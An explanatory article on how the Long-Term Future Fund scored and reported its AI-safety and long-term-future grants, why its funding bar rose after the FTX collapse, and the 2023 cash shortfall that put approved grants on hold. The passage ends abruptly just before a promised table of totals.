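# The Long-Term Future Fund's grant reports and its 2023 funding shortage

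## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose its grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, chiefly from advanced artificial intelligence. EA Funds ran it alongside three other funds, with money from donors in and around effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good. The LTFF started in 2017. Few others made grants for AI safety at the time, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. AI safety is the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. EA Funds has since closed the LTFF and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page dates the new fund's launch to August 2026.

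The fund's remit also covered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, but AI dominated its grants. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held a public question-and-answer session that December, one participant went through the list of past grants and counted more than half of the money for AI, about nineteen times the sum for pandemics. Earlier in the session, Jonas Vollmer, then the head of EA Funds, had said that an important reason for the small number of pandemic grants was that few people applied for them.

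### What the fund paid for

A typical grant paid one person to work for some months. The average grant from March 2022 to March 2023 was about $34,600. Some grants were stipends for independent researchers, and others were upskilling grants, which paid people to study or retrain for work on AI safety or a related risk. The fund also paid for small projects such as workshops and translations, and gave new organisations some of their first money. As she prepared to step down as chair, Asya Bergal (2023) wrote *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, in which she named several grantees as great successes. They include Robert Miles, who explains AI risk on YouTube, and SERI MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers.

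The managers had practical reasons for making small grants. In the 2020 session, one of them said that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025), very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many private donors disliked giving to individuals or very young organisations because gifts to recipients without charity status were often not tax-deductible. The fund was legally set up to make such grants, and its managers could quickly collect references on a single person. They were less confident that they could judge an organisation that wanted $500,000 or more every year. Another manager argued that AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly, so stipends gave talented people something useful to do until the organisations had room for them. He was sceptical of independent research as a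 permanent way of working, though some of his colleagues liked it much more.

By 2023 the LTFF differed from Open Philanthropy mostly in the size of its grants. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a second public session, includes a rough estimate that Open Philanthropy made a similar number of grants for the long-term future, each 10 to 20 times as large. Bergal, who worked for both funders, estimated the overlap between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and the applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes at around 10%. She also said that Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety research at the time. Other funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the newer Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, but Bergal thought of the LTFF as the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker, because anyone could apply for any kind of project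 on any day.

*Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, the launch post for a fund aimed at a wider public, recommended the LTFF to donors who already knew the field well and noted that the LTFF deliberately did not choose grants for being easy to explain. The LTFF was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had historically supplied about 40% of its money.

### The part-time managers

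The fund managers, who made the grant decisions, mostly had other jobs. In 2020 there were five, all volunteers. By August 2023, Bergal wrote, managers generally gave the fund between 3 and 10 hours a week, and EA Funds had a single full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. One manager estimated that the fund was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff.

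The LTFF used part-time grantmakers partly to save money, but also because it wanted people who spent most of their time doing the sort of work they wanted grantees to do. In the closing announcement, Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers lose contact with research and with building organisations, and seldom develop deep views of their own about either. Bergal was not convinced that people with good direct work to do should take on grantmaking at all, and she thought the arrangement had worked badly as the fund grew. Part-timers had no line manager and had to fit deadlines around their main jobs. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer, but the mean across the fund's history was 54 days, because a small number of applicants waited very long.

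Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, wrote in a comment on Bergal's essay that managers short of time relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so a person they already knew of had a much better chance than an equally promising stranger. If Kagan is right, a rejection from the LTFF is weaker evidence about a project than it looks, at least when the applicant came from outside effective altruism. The Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, has a full-time team, according to EA Funds' announcement.

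### From the form to the decision

The fund took applications in three rounds a year until Bergal became chair in February 2021. She replaced the rounds with a form that stayed open all year.

The fund rejected some applications after a first reading, without a full evaluation. Every acceptance rate it published depends on whether it counts these desk rejections. The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers January 2022 to April 2023 and gives a rate of 50.0% without desk rejections and 37.4% with them, which implies that about a quarter of applications were desk-rejected.

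The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, called the principal investigator, who weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and then gave a score from −5 to +5. Zero meant no impact, and a negative score meant the manager expected harm. Other managers could then add their own scores. In 2023, the managers said they disagreed most over applicants who combined high promise with warning signs, research that one manager found exciting and another thought useless, and unusually high stipend requests. If the average score cleared the funding threshold, the fund approved the grant. The threshold has varied between 2 and 3, so the managers turned down many projects they expected to do some good.

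It is a little unclear how many people scored each application. One answer in the September 2023 session was two or three, with more for large grants or those near the funding bar. Another was that a single manager evaluated the vast majority and the chair then checked the result. These answers are consistent if the chair counts as the second scorer. Bergal described the same default and regretted that a "lively epistemic forum" had become a "solitary grantmaking machine".

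Approved grants still had to go through a few final steps. *Our grantmaking process* describes these steps for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), an AI-only fund from the same team with nearly the same procedure. Reviewers with knowledge of charity law examine each approved grant, almost all pass, and the applicant signs the paperwork.

Some time later the grant would normally appear in a payout report, the fund's published account of its grants in a given period. A payout report always gives totals and sometimes reasons. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), for instance, the managers explain that they were again funding Ought, a nonprofit AI research lab, partly because it drew almost all its income from two sources and wanted more sources. Later reports leave out some grants. In the report for 2022 and early 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in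 total, had asked for no public write-up.

### Why one enthusiast could carry a grant

When scores are averaged, how strongly each manager feels affects the result. If the bar is 2.5 and three managers give an application 5, 2 and 1, it averages 2.7 and passes, even though two of them scored it below the bar. An application that gets a 2 from all three fails. A majority vote would reject both, and a committee seeking consensus would plausibly prefer the second.

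The managers wanted this result because they practised what they called hits-based giving. They believed that most of the good from a set of grants comes from a few large successes, so a funder should accept many failures to catch them. An idea with that potential will often look wrong to most reviewers and very good to one. The ARM Fund compares the approach to venture capital, where an investor backs many start-ups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed. But an investor can lose no more than the stake, while a bad grant can leave the world worse off (by speeding up dangerous AI research, say). The scoring scale allowed for such harm by including negative scores. If the manager who gave the first application a 1 had given it −2 instead, the average would have dropped to 1.7 and the application would have failed.

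Scores of 3, 3 and 2 pass as easily as 5, 2 and 1, so averaging does not favour disagreement as such. The rule also did not make the managers bold. In the 2020 session, one participant from the fund's side called the mechanism near-optimal but still thought the LTFF slightly too risk-averse. A manager complained of pressure towards safer grants and believed the fund had lost much of its expected value as a result.

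In a post for donors in August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund explained that managers generally scored an application to decide whether it belonged above or below the bar, not to estimate how much good each dollar would do. Once an application was clearly on one side, they stopped refining its score, which is a sensible use of limited time. As a result, the difference between a 4.5 and a 3.8 means little, while the difference between a 2.6 and a 2.4 might reflect real deliberation. This also causes trouble when the bar moves, because applications that were safely above the old bar, and so were scored only roughly, may be close to the new one.

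### How a budget fixes the bar

For the same post, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down to find out how many a given sum would fund. An invented example with six applications works the same way.

| Application | Average score | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stipend for a researcher with published safety work | 3.6 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
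| B. First-year costs of a new research group | 3.2 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| C. Workshop on AI governance | 2.8 | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| D. Upskilling grant for a software engineer | 2.6 | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| E. Stipend for a recent graduate with an untested idea | 2.2 | $40,000 | $220,000 |
| F. Printing of an introductory book | 1.4 | $10,000 | $230,000 |

The fund can pay for A to E with $220,000, so the bar, which is the lowest score that wins a grant, is 2.2. With $150,000 it can pay only for A, B and C, and the bar rises to 2.8. The managers now reject D and E, the proposals from the engineer and the graduate, even though the proposals and the managers' opinion of them are the same as before.

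C and D are the marginal grants at the smaller budget, because slightly less money would remove C and slightly more would add D. A donor who gives another $30,000 at that point funds D. Donors can easily assume that such a gift pays for something like A, or for the average of A, B and C, and the August 2023 post was largely an attempt to correct that assumption.

More good applications can also raise the bar. If the budget returns to $220,000 and a seventh application, G, has a score of 3.4 and a cost of $60,000, the fund pays for A, G, B and C, which come to $210,000, and cannot afford D. The bar is again 2.8, this time because of stronger competition. In 2023 the LTFF reported both unusually low donations and unusually many good applications, so a higher bar in that year does not by itself show how large the funding shortfall was.

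Because the fund took applications continuously, it could not rank a year's applicants and fund them from the top down. The managers had to set the bar in advance by guessing how much money and how many good applicants would come. In calmer times, according to the 2020 session, they generally funded whatever cleared the bar without explicitly considering the fund's balance, and for two years this came to about $1.5 million a year and left no significant reserve.

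### Why there were no savings to fall back on

The LTFF evened out its spending over a few months, so high donations in August might help pay for grants in September and October. But it generally did not save from one year to the next, so it had no large reserve to keep its bar for grants steady through a bad year. The managers planned to look for more applicants and lower the bar if donations were unexpectedly high, and to raise the bar or refer applicants to other funders if donations fell short.

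In the August 2023 post, the fund's managers gave three reasons for not saving donations to spend later. They did not consider themselves experts on whether money for the long-term future does more good now or later, and preferred to leave that decision to donors, who could hold on to their money if they thought the LTFF's current grants were too weak. Money in the fund's bank account would also earn less than it could with individuals or large foundations, which were freer to take investment risks. Finally, donors had complained about funds that left their donations unspent. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tried to choose the best grants over decades. The managers said they were open to changing their policy if donors felt strongly about it.

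Not saving money could lead the fund to support a weaker application one year and reject a stronger one the next. In the invented example, suppose that the same six applications arrive two years running, and that donors give $220,000 in the first year and $150,000 in the second. Without saving, the fund supports E, which scored 2.2, in the first year and rejects D, which scored 2.6, in the second. If it had saved the $40,000 that went to E, it could have funded A to D in both years, and the bar would have stayed at 2.6. The managers' reasons for not saving may still outweigh this loss, particularly if the money would have sat unused for long, but the policy made the bar depend almost entirely on what donors had given in the previous few months.

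## 2017 to October 2022: detailed reports and a growing pool of applicants

The LTFF's earliest reports explain very little. Nick Beckstead led the fund for its first two rounds, when most of the money went to established organisations. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) found no informative write-ups from that time. The team behind the November 2018 grants backed more and riskier projects, and began to explain its choices at length.

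The report on the April 2019 round was the most detailed. In it, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, and the manager who most favored a grant usually wrote the case for it. Oliver Habryka, who also worked on the online forum LessWrong, wrote 15 of these cases. He tried to give his actual reasons, even when he knew of an argument that would be easier to defend in public, and he disclosed that he lived in the same house as one grantee. Other managers wrote much less. Alex Zhu, for example, justified three grants of $30,000 for independent AI safety research mainly by saying that the research looked promising and that he learned a lot from talking to each researcher.

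A recommendation did not guarantee a grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which then checked the fund's grants before paying them, declined to pay for one person's work on preventing burnout. CEA was still deciding whether to pay $28,000 for copies of a Harry Potter fan novel, meant as prizes at mathematics olympiads, when a private donor took over that project. A different donor funded the burnout work. The official version of the report, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), therefore lists 21 grants totaling $875,150.

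### Two arguments for a grant

Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student in computer science, asked for money so that he could spend less time teaching and more on AI safety. He was working on impact measures, which are meant to let an AI system finish a task without changing the world more than necessary. In Turner's example, a system built to make as many paperclips as possible would, with an impact measure, stop after a few thousand.

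Habryka recommended $30,000, mostly because he liked how Turner worked. Turner had publicly reviewed a long list of mathematics textbooks he had read, had asked for criticism early, and had started on open problems well before finishing the standard background reading. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of AI safety, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. He also worried about drawing attention away from better approaches. He still recommended the grant because other researchers, whose judgement on this question he trusted more than his own, were excited about the work. Without their endorsement, he wrote, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none. A student with the same proposal but no such endorsement might well have received nothing, and the report would not have mentioned the application.

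A larger grant, $200,000 to David Krueger, appears in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants totaling $1,650,795. Krueger had just joined the faculty at Cambridge and wanted to pay PhD students and buy computing power for a new AI safety group. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, thought only one university group in the world had a critical mass of people doing technical AI safety research. He estimated that training in such a group would save students six months to a year of reading and orientation after they graduated. The group might also attract researchers with no connection to effective altruism, which he considered the largest but least certain benefit.

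Gleave looked through a list of prospective students himself and found several strong ones. A current student in the department confirmed that computing power was short, with about two graphics processors per student. Gleave's main worry was that Krueger could spend the money as he liked, perhaps on a student whom the LTFF would not have funded. He also thought that the shortage of mentors, which made a new group so valuable, might soon ease. Even if it did, he wrote, the grant "(barely) clears the bar" on its expected short-term impact alone. The LTFF arranged to recover up to $120,000 if the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided to support Krueger too.

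Managers seldom state the most they would pay, but Gleave did so for a grant of $41,869 to an anonymous PhD student whose university stipend was about $21,000 a year. He expected an extra $20,000 a year, spent on things like a cleaner and office equipment, to free between two and eight hours a week for research. That comes to between $50 and $200 an hour over a working year of about 50 weeks. For a typical junior AI safety researcher, he would gladly pay $50 an hour, lean towards paying $100 and lean against paying $200. These figures cover only one kind of grant, and a candidate's record could shift them by a factor of four in either direction.

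### What the reports left out

Both reports leave out the rejected applications. Almost 100 people and organisations applied in the April 2019 round, so about three-quarters of the applications are missing from the list. Most of the public information about the rejected applications comes from Habryka's replies to comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's report.

When asked why applications had failed, Habryka listed common reasons. Some plans looked good, but he could not judge the applicant without spending time he did not have. Some carried risks that the applicant had not considered. He could not understand some plans and expected others to fail, often because they were very ambitious and had few resources. A few people had asked for less than the minimum grant of $10,000.

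Habryka estimated that an application from a stranger took five to ten extra hours of interviews and reference checks, and he expected the average grant to do more harm than good if managers skipped them. Some promising projects therefore went unfunded because managers didn't have enough time.

Money was also short. Late in the round the managers adopted a new method. Each nominated grants worth 15% of the budget, which normally went through unless a colleague vetoed them. They also each nominated grants worth 45% of the budget, and added these up until the budget ran out. Habryka believed the next grants would have been at most about 20% less valuable than the weakest ones the fund made, and that every round left many applications of roughly that quality. This was his impression, and he published no scores to support it, but it is direct testimony that the LTFF was refusing projects it considered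 nearly as good as those it funded more than three years before FTX collapsed.

Four applicants let the public see the feedback they had received:

- The EA Hotel offered nearly free lodging in Blackpool to people working on effective altruist projects. Habryka had several concerns, including the risk of an unhealthy culture there, but by the time he posted his comments he favoured paying its costs for the next year.
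- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute studies threats that include nuclear war and AI. He had given its application a positive recommendation, though not a very positive one.
- ALLFED works on feeding people after a catastrophe. He thought its work decent but was not excited about its central idea.
- Jeffrey Ladish wanted to study how civilisation might recover from a collapse. Habryka warmed to him without being convinced that the subject deserved the money.

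The first two are documented cases of projects that got nothing in that round although a manager thought them worth supporting. Neither was purely an AI safety project. A fifth applicant, who had requested $12,375 to build a database of people working on AI safety and other extreme risks, also asked for an explanation in the comments. Habryka promised one and then postponed it.

Partial refusals are a little easier to find, because the fund wrote up the part it approved. The forecasting website Metaculus asked for $150,000 in 2019 and received $70,000, because Habryka doubted that it would do well without someone working on it full-time. In the report for late 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described a $20,000 grant to a PhD student for time to read about AI safety. They would not also pay to release him from teaching, partly because they were unsure about the quality of his research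 at that stage.

Some write-ups also hint at a general policy. In 2021 Gleave explained that he was often hesitant to fund PhDs because strong candidates could usually get money from universities or governments, so the LTFF would see a disproportionate number of people whom other funders had rejected. He made an exception for one applicant who, as a foreigner in Britain after Brexit, was ineligible for most of the usual sources of funding.

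### A review of the early grantees

The LTFF did not systematically check what became of its grants. Habryka said in 2019 that proper follow-up would take more time than the managers had, and that he would look closely at past work when a grantee applied again. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, attempted an outside review two years later. He searched for each grantee from November 2018 and April 2019 on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged from the results whether the project had met expectations. He mostly did not contact the grantees, because he wanted most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time.

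| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), accounting for 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere could find enough information to judge only 17 of the 23. He put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share by money. He found this a little disappointing but thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better.

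One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles. His YouTube videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, and thought that even 30 cents would be cheap, allowing for Miles's other income. He could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

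These counts are rough. When Sempere followed up on some grantees who had seemed to produce nothing, he learned that their work was unpublished or hard to find, so the six grants with little information could belong in any of the other rows. He kept his notes on individual grantees private, apart from two examples, to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. He also had ties to the fund. According to the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), he received $41,337 for independent research in its November 2020 round. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, was a past grantee and a guest manager in early 2021. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

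Even a perfect review of these grants could not show whether the LTFF was right to refuse the other applications. Suppose it refused 75 in April 2019. If 40% of those projects would have succeeded with a grant, the fund missed 30 successes, and its managers were only slightly better than chance at picking successful projects. If 5% would have succeeded, it missed about four, and the managers chose very well. Sempere's table would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a reviewer would have to compare applicants who scored just below the cutoff for funding with those just above it, and the fund did not publish the list of applicants or their scores. The comparison would still be messy, because some rejected projects find money elsewhere, as happened with both of the grants that CEA did not pay for in 2019.

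### More applications and shorter reports

The detailed reports were hard to keep up. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) still has individual write-ups for $415,697 in grants. By November, Habryka had time only for short explanations of grants worth $471,000, and he planned to add more detail later.

The November 2020 round drew three times as many applications as the round before it, and twice as many that the managers scored as good. The managers' best guess was that better publicity had caused the increase, especially through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) had reported in September that it was adding two managers with backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, Gleave and Bergal, partly because it expected more strong applications in those areas.

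The LTFF received 211 applications in 2020, or about 18 a month. This rose to about 35 a month in late 2021 and 69 a month in 2022. Bergal's count of 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 is consistent with the 2022 rate. Grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the period Bergal counted, so the number of applications that did not become grants grew from 177 to about 615. Some of the 615 may have been withdrawn or still awaiting a decision, but most must have been rejections, and the public learned almost nothing about them.

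Bergal's switch to a year-round application form probably contributed to both the growth and the thinner record. Managers had been able to plan around a few busy weeks in each round, but now they had deadlines all year. Each report also no longer covered a single application round, so readers could not easily compare the number of grants with the number of applications, as they could in April 2019.

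In 2020 the managers also heard that detailed reports might be putting off applicants who wanted privacy. That November they made their first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a PhD student in AI safety. They asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher outside the fund, to check it, and he thought it was clearly above the bar for funding. The managers treated anonymity as an experiment and asked readers whether to repeat it. By the end of 2021, public reports were optional for every grantee.

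The report for late 2021 covers 34 grantees and $2,081,577. The fund attributed the shorter write-ups to the larger number of grants and the managers' limited time. Some entries run to several paragraphs, but others give only a name, a sum and a purpose. An anonymous researcher received $90,000 for six months of work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), and the only explanation is one sentence about the person's strong track record. By comparison, the write-up of Turner's 2019 grant, which was a third of that size, included more than a page of argument.

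After that report, Bergal stopped requiring managers to write payout reports. The fund listed its grants in a public database instead and did not publish another payout report until 2023. Bergal had hoped that managers would keep writing about their grants voluntarily, but few did. She later thought it was obvious that they would not without her active encouragement.

Bergal saw the change as a trade-off between explaining the fund's decisions, which could help the wider community think better, and using the same hours to make more good grants. She had always believed more in the second, at least for the LTFF, and thought that optional reporting had also brought in better applications. She accepted that others could reasonably disagree, and several people had told her they were disappointed by the lack of detailed reports.

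The detailed reports had also drawn complaints. One reader of the April 2019 report argued at length that the olympiad books lacked proper evidence and would put newcomers off effective altruism. Others praised the openness and worried that rude comments would end it. One of them predicted that the thread would make future grantmakers less willing to publish their reasons and even less willing to discuss them. Bergal did not cite hostile comments when she explained the change, so the prediction may have come true for a different reason.

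Outsiders cannot easily judge the trade she made, because some of the grants that optional reporting attracted are not public. Undisclosed grants received only about 11% of the money between January 2022 and April 2023. The database listed most of the rest, but usually without the doubts and comparisons that had helped readers of the 2019 and 2021 write-ups work out what the managers would refuse.

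### Plentiful money in 2022

In early 2021 the LTFF hoped to spend $3–8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020, but was still looking for the money. It had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million. Later that year it approached larger institutional funders so that it could make every grant its managers thought was above their funding bar. The fund received two large grants at the end of 2021, and Bergal expected it to rely mainly on such funders from then on.

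Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, ran his own grants programme that winter. He had about $1.5 million to give away and received 656 applications, on subjects from antibiotics to voting. He described the programme in a February 2022 post, *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*. He had planned to ask the LTFF to consider some of his AI safety applicants so that he could spend his own money on other causes. Before he could ask, the LTFF offered to fund every good AI-related proposal he received. Someone else then offered to pay for the ones the LTFF did not want.

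Alexander concluded that "AI alignment has lots of cash". He wrote that large donors would compete for any really good charity in the field, so he wondered why such a charity would need to come to him. An applicant's lack of funding could therefore look like a bad sign.

His account is one person's summary of an informal offer, and the managers would still have decided which proposals were good. In the second half of 2021, they turned down nearly half of the applications they evaluated in full. In April 2019, the managers had stopped at the end of a fixed budget, and Habryka thought the next projects in line were almost as good. But from the end of 2021 until October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed, a rejected AI safety project was more likely to have failed to convince the managers, or to get enough of their time, than to have narrowly missed out for lack of money.

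## November 2022 to July 2023: the FTX collapse and the first rise in the bar

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders paid for the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that opened in 2022 and quickly became one of the largest supporters of work on AI risk and other long-term problems. In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The exchange could not pay them and went bankrupt, which also ended the Future Fund.

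FTX's collapse soon affected the LTFF, although FTX did not own it. People who had relied on the Future Fund, or had planned to apply to it, needed money from someone else, and the LTFF was always open to applications. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal attributed part of the increase to the collapse. She also wrote that each decision had become harder and more important because the field had less money overall. Some of the growth probably had other causes, since applications had already doubled between late 2021 and 2022, while the Future Fund was still making grants, and public concern about AI was rising quickly by early 2023.

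The collapse also took up managers' time. Bergal said at least one of them was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. Kagan left the LTFF because she had too little time for it alongside her work on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds. She decided not to come back, partly because she had become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision.

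### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

In the same month, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community. Its staff still made some grants, mostly urgent ones that they expected to clear any likely new bar. The pause lasted until about the end of December. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) that FTX was only one reason for a higher bar. Meta's share price had also fallen, which shrank the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, and more and more people were seeking grants.

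To set the new bar, team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants (those meant to improve the long-term future) that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some grants by funders linked to FTX. They ranked one grant above another if they would have chosen it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million for a project might do far more good than the next.

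The staff then worked out what they could afford. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends about 8% of its starting capital every year will run out in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% will last about 50. They divided the ranking into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier. Karnofsky called the whole exercise "very messy". The staff agreed to fund tier 4 and better, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, for example when a grant took little time to investigate.

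About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single estimate of what would still qualify. He stressed that falling below the new bar did not make the other 45% bad grants. He expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist spending to stay level or rise. Projects that fell below the bar were therefore mostly losing to stronger competitors, some of which the Future Fund might otherwise have funded.

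Readers asked Karnofsky to publish the ranked list, and several organisations offered to have their own tiers published. One reader, who worked on starting new charities, argued that other funders could use the list to find gaps. Another replied that this would work only if Open Philanthropy also published the requests it refused. Karnofsky gave the percentages but said he could not say much publicly about the bar, because it was defined by comparison with specific grants that his staff knew well.

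### From 2.0 to 2.5

The LTFF raised its own bar at about the same time, from an average score of 2.0 to 2.5. According to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the new bar applied from November 2022 to July 2023.

Zhang and Parikh, posting as Linch and calebp (2023), wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that Bergal had estimated the new bar from the funding gaps and spare resources of longtermist organisations in general. Zhang explained that the LTFF had tried in 2021 and 2022 to keep its bar close to Open Philanthropy's as part of a shared standard. He thought the two bars had become very different only in 2023, especially after June, when the LTFF ran short of cash.

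A funder that still has money can have good reason to refuse grants it would have made a month earlier. If strong projects have just lost their backers, some will soon apply, and money spent on an application that scored 2.2 cannot go to a later one that scores 3. But this justifies only a short wait for a fund that generally did not save from year to year.

In 2022, too, the LTFF spent more than it received. It took in $7.4 million in donations and paid out between about $10 million and $12 million, depending on which of its posts one uses. Even so, the managers consistently attributed the first rise in the bar to the state of the field and later rises to the fund's own finances. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that the bar rose again "a few times" because of the fund's cash problems and peaked around September 2023.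 By August 2023 it was 2.9.

Zhang described a typical applicant affected by the higher bar as a final-year student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a research project. A fairly prominent researcher is excited about the idea, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant has shown some interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would be just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below the new bar of 2.5.

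Daniel Eth, a guest manager, said the main benefit of many such grants was the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at AI safety research. If he was right, most of the refused projects would have achieved little, and the LTFF's loss depends on how many unusually good researchers it missed, which nobody can tell from the applications alone.

### What the 28% figure means

In the April 2023 payout report, Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the LTFF had made earlier in 2022. This is the share of grants approved under the old bar whose average scores were below 2.5. If the fund had made 200 grants, for example, 56 of them would have scored between 2.0 and 2.5. The true total was probably close to 200, since the LTFF paid out about 20 grants a month over the period of the report. Because the 28% is a share of grants,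 it is not directly comparable with Open Philanthropy's 45%, which is a share of money.

Bergal stated one important assumption, that the managers' scores were consistent, so that a 2.3 in February 2022 meant the same as a 2.3 a year later. Several managers had joined or left in between. The 28% estimate also depends entirely on the difference between scores such as 2.4 and 2.6, which managers had little reason to distinguish because they scored carefully only near the bar, then 2.0.

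The managers might also have scored differently if they had known that the bar was 2.5. A manager who badly wanted to fund something would presumably have scored it higher, which would make the true loss smaller than 28%. Scarcer money would have the opposite effect, because managers who saw each dollar as more valuable would have marked down some old applications even if the projects hadn't changed. In early 2022, for example, Zhang recommended $200,000 for three people to build Manifold Markets, a forecasting site where users bet play money. By June 2023 he still thought the team was doing well and was broadly glad to have the site, but he was less sure of the grant's value, partly because $200,000 was "arguably much more costly now than a year ago".

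The 28% refers to grants that people received, but it also allows a rough estimate of how many later applicants the higher bar affected. About 360 applications arrived between January and April 2023. The fund's overall acceptance rate since January 2022, counting desk rejections, was 37%. At that rate, about 135 of the applications would have cleared the old bar, and 28% of 135 is 38. The first rise may therefore have led the fund to reject around 40 applicants in four months whom it would otherwise have funded. The real number could easily be half or twice that, because the acceptance rate mixes decisions made under both bars and because the managers thought applications were getting stronger.

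The LTFF could have paid people less instead of refusing more of them. Habryka had been using industry pay minus 30% as a guide for stipends. In the same payout report, he was undecided but thought it plausible that the fund should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people, so that it could cope better with sudden drops in funding. For example, a fund that can afford only 72 of 100 equally expensive grants could pay for all 100 by cutting each one by 28%, if the applicants still accepted.

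### About a month's money

By the summer of 2023 the LTFF was itself short of money. It had spent an average of about $1 million a month in March, April and May, and on 3 July it had $992,870.53 in reserve. Zhang put recent donations at about $100,000 a month. At those rates, the reserve would have lasted a little over a month. Bergal wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year, though a year of spending at the spring rate would have cost about $12 million.

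EA Funds reported that donations to the LTFF had been falling for a year. In their August appeal, Linch and calebp guessed that this was largely because of the FTX crash and the larger funding gaps it had left at other longtermist organisations, which were now competing for the same donors. They thought poor returns on technology shares and cryptocurrency had also contributed. Open Philanthropy was also replacing its guaranteed grants to the fund with a temporary offer to match other people's donations.

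### Grants that passed but had to wait

The managers responded by putting on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the bar of 2.5. At its usual pace of about 20 grants a month, the LTFF would have held back about eight a month. Bergal called the hold a temporary response to uncertainty about future income. She expected to make "several" of these grants after the fundraising, so some applicants were likely to get nothing.

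The grants on hold are much clearer evidence than ordinary rejections that good projects were going unfunded. Managers had already scored these grants above a bar that was higher than in 2022, and the stated reason for the delay was a lack of money.

At least some of them were for AI safety. Habryka wrote in August that many grants in the pipeline were "blocked on lack of funding" and looked quite solid to him. He attributed part of the backlog to SERI MATS participants who wanted to continue the research they had begun there. He thought their applications were better than usual and could not wait long.

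Applicants did not know about the hold at first. In a comment on the forum version of the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), one reader asked whether the fund had told them. The reader had just spoken to an applicant who had never heard of the hold and suspected that it applied to them. Someone from the fund replied that they planned to notify people that week, unless donations suddenly increased. Another applicant had applied at the end of April and sent two emails over about four months without getting a reply. The fund apologised and said that an email explaining the situation should just have arrived.

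The managers also tried to pass held applications to other funders. Zhang said in the September session that this was one cause of delay, because referring an application and waiting for donations both took time. Parikh had the impression that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but could not afford. Bergal, who also worked there, said that many of its grantmakers had very little time and that only one person worked full-time on technical AI safety grants.

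One participant in the session asked the LTFF to publish the waiting applications with their scores, so that donors could fund them directly. Parikh asked whether identifying details were important and offered a fictional example of an application instead. The participant wanted real projects, because an LTFF endorsement would have been a strong signal to other donors.

The fund did not say how many of the held grants it eventually paid. The only clue is the award dates listed by Zhang and colleagues. The totals below exclude grants without public reports and several that the managers described separately.

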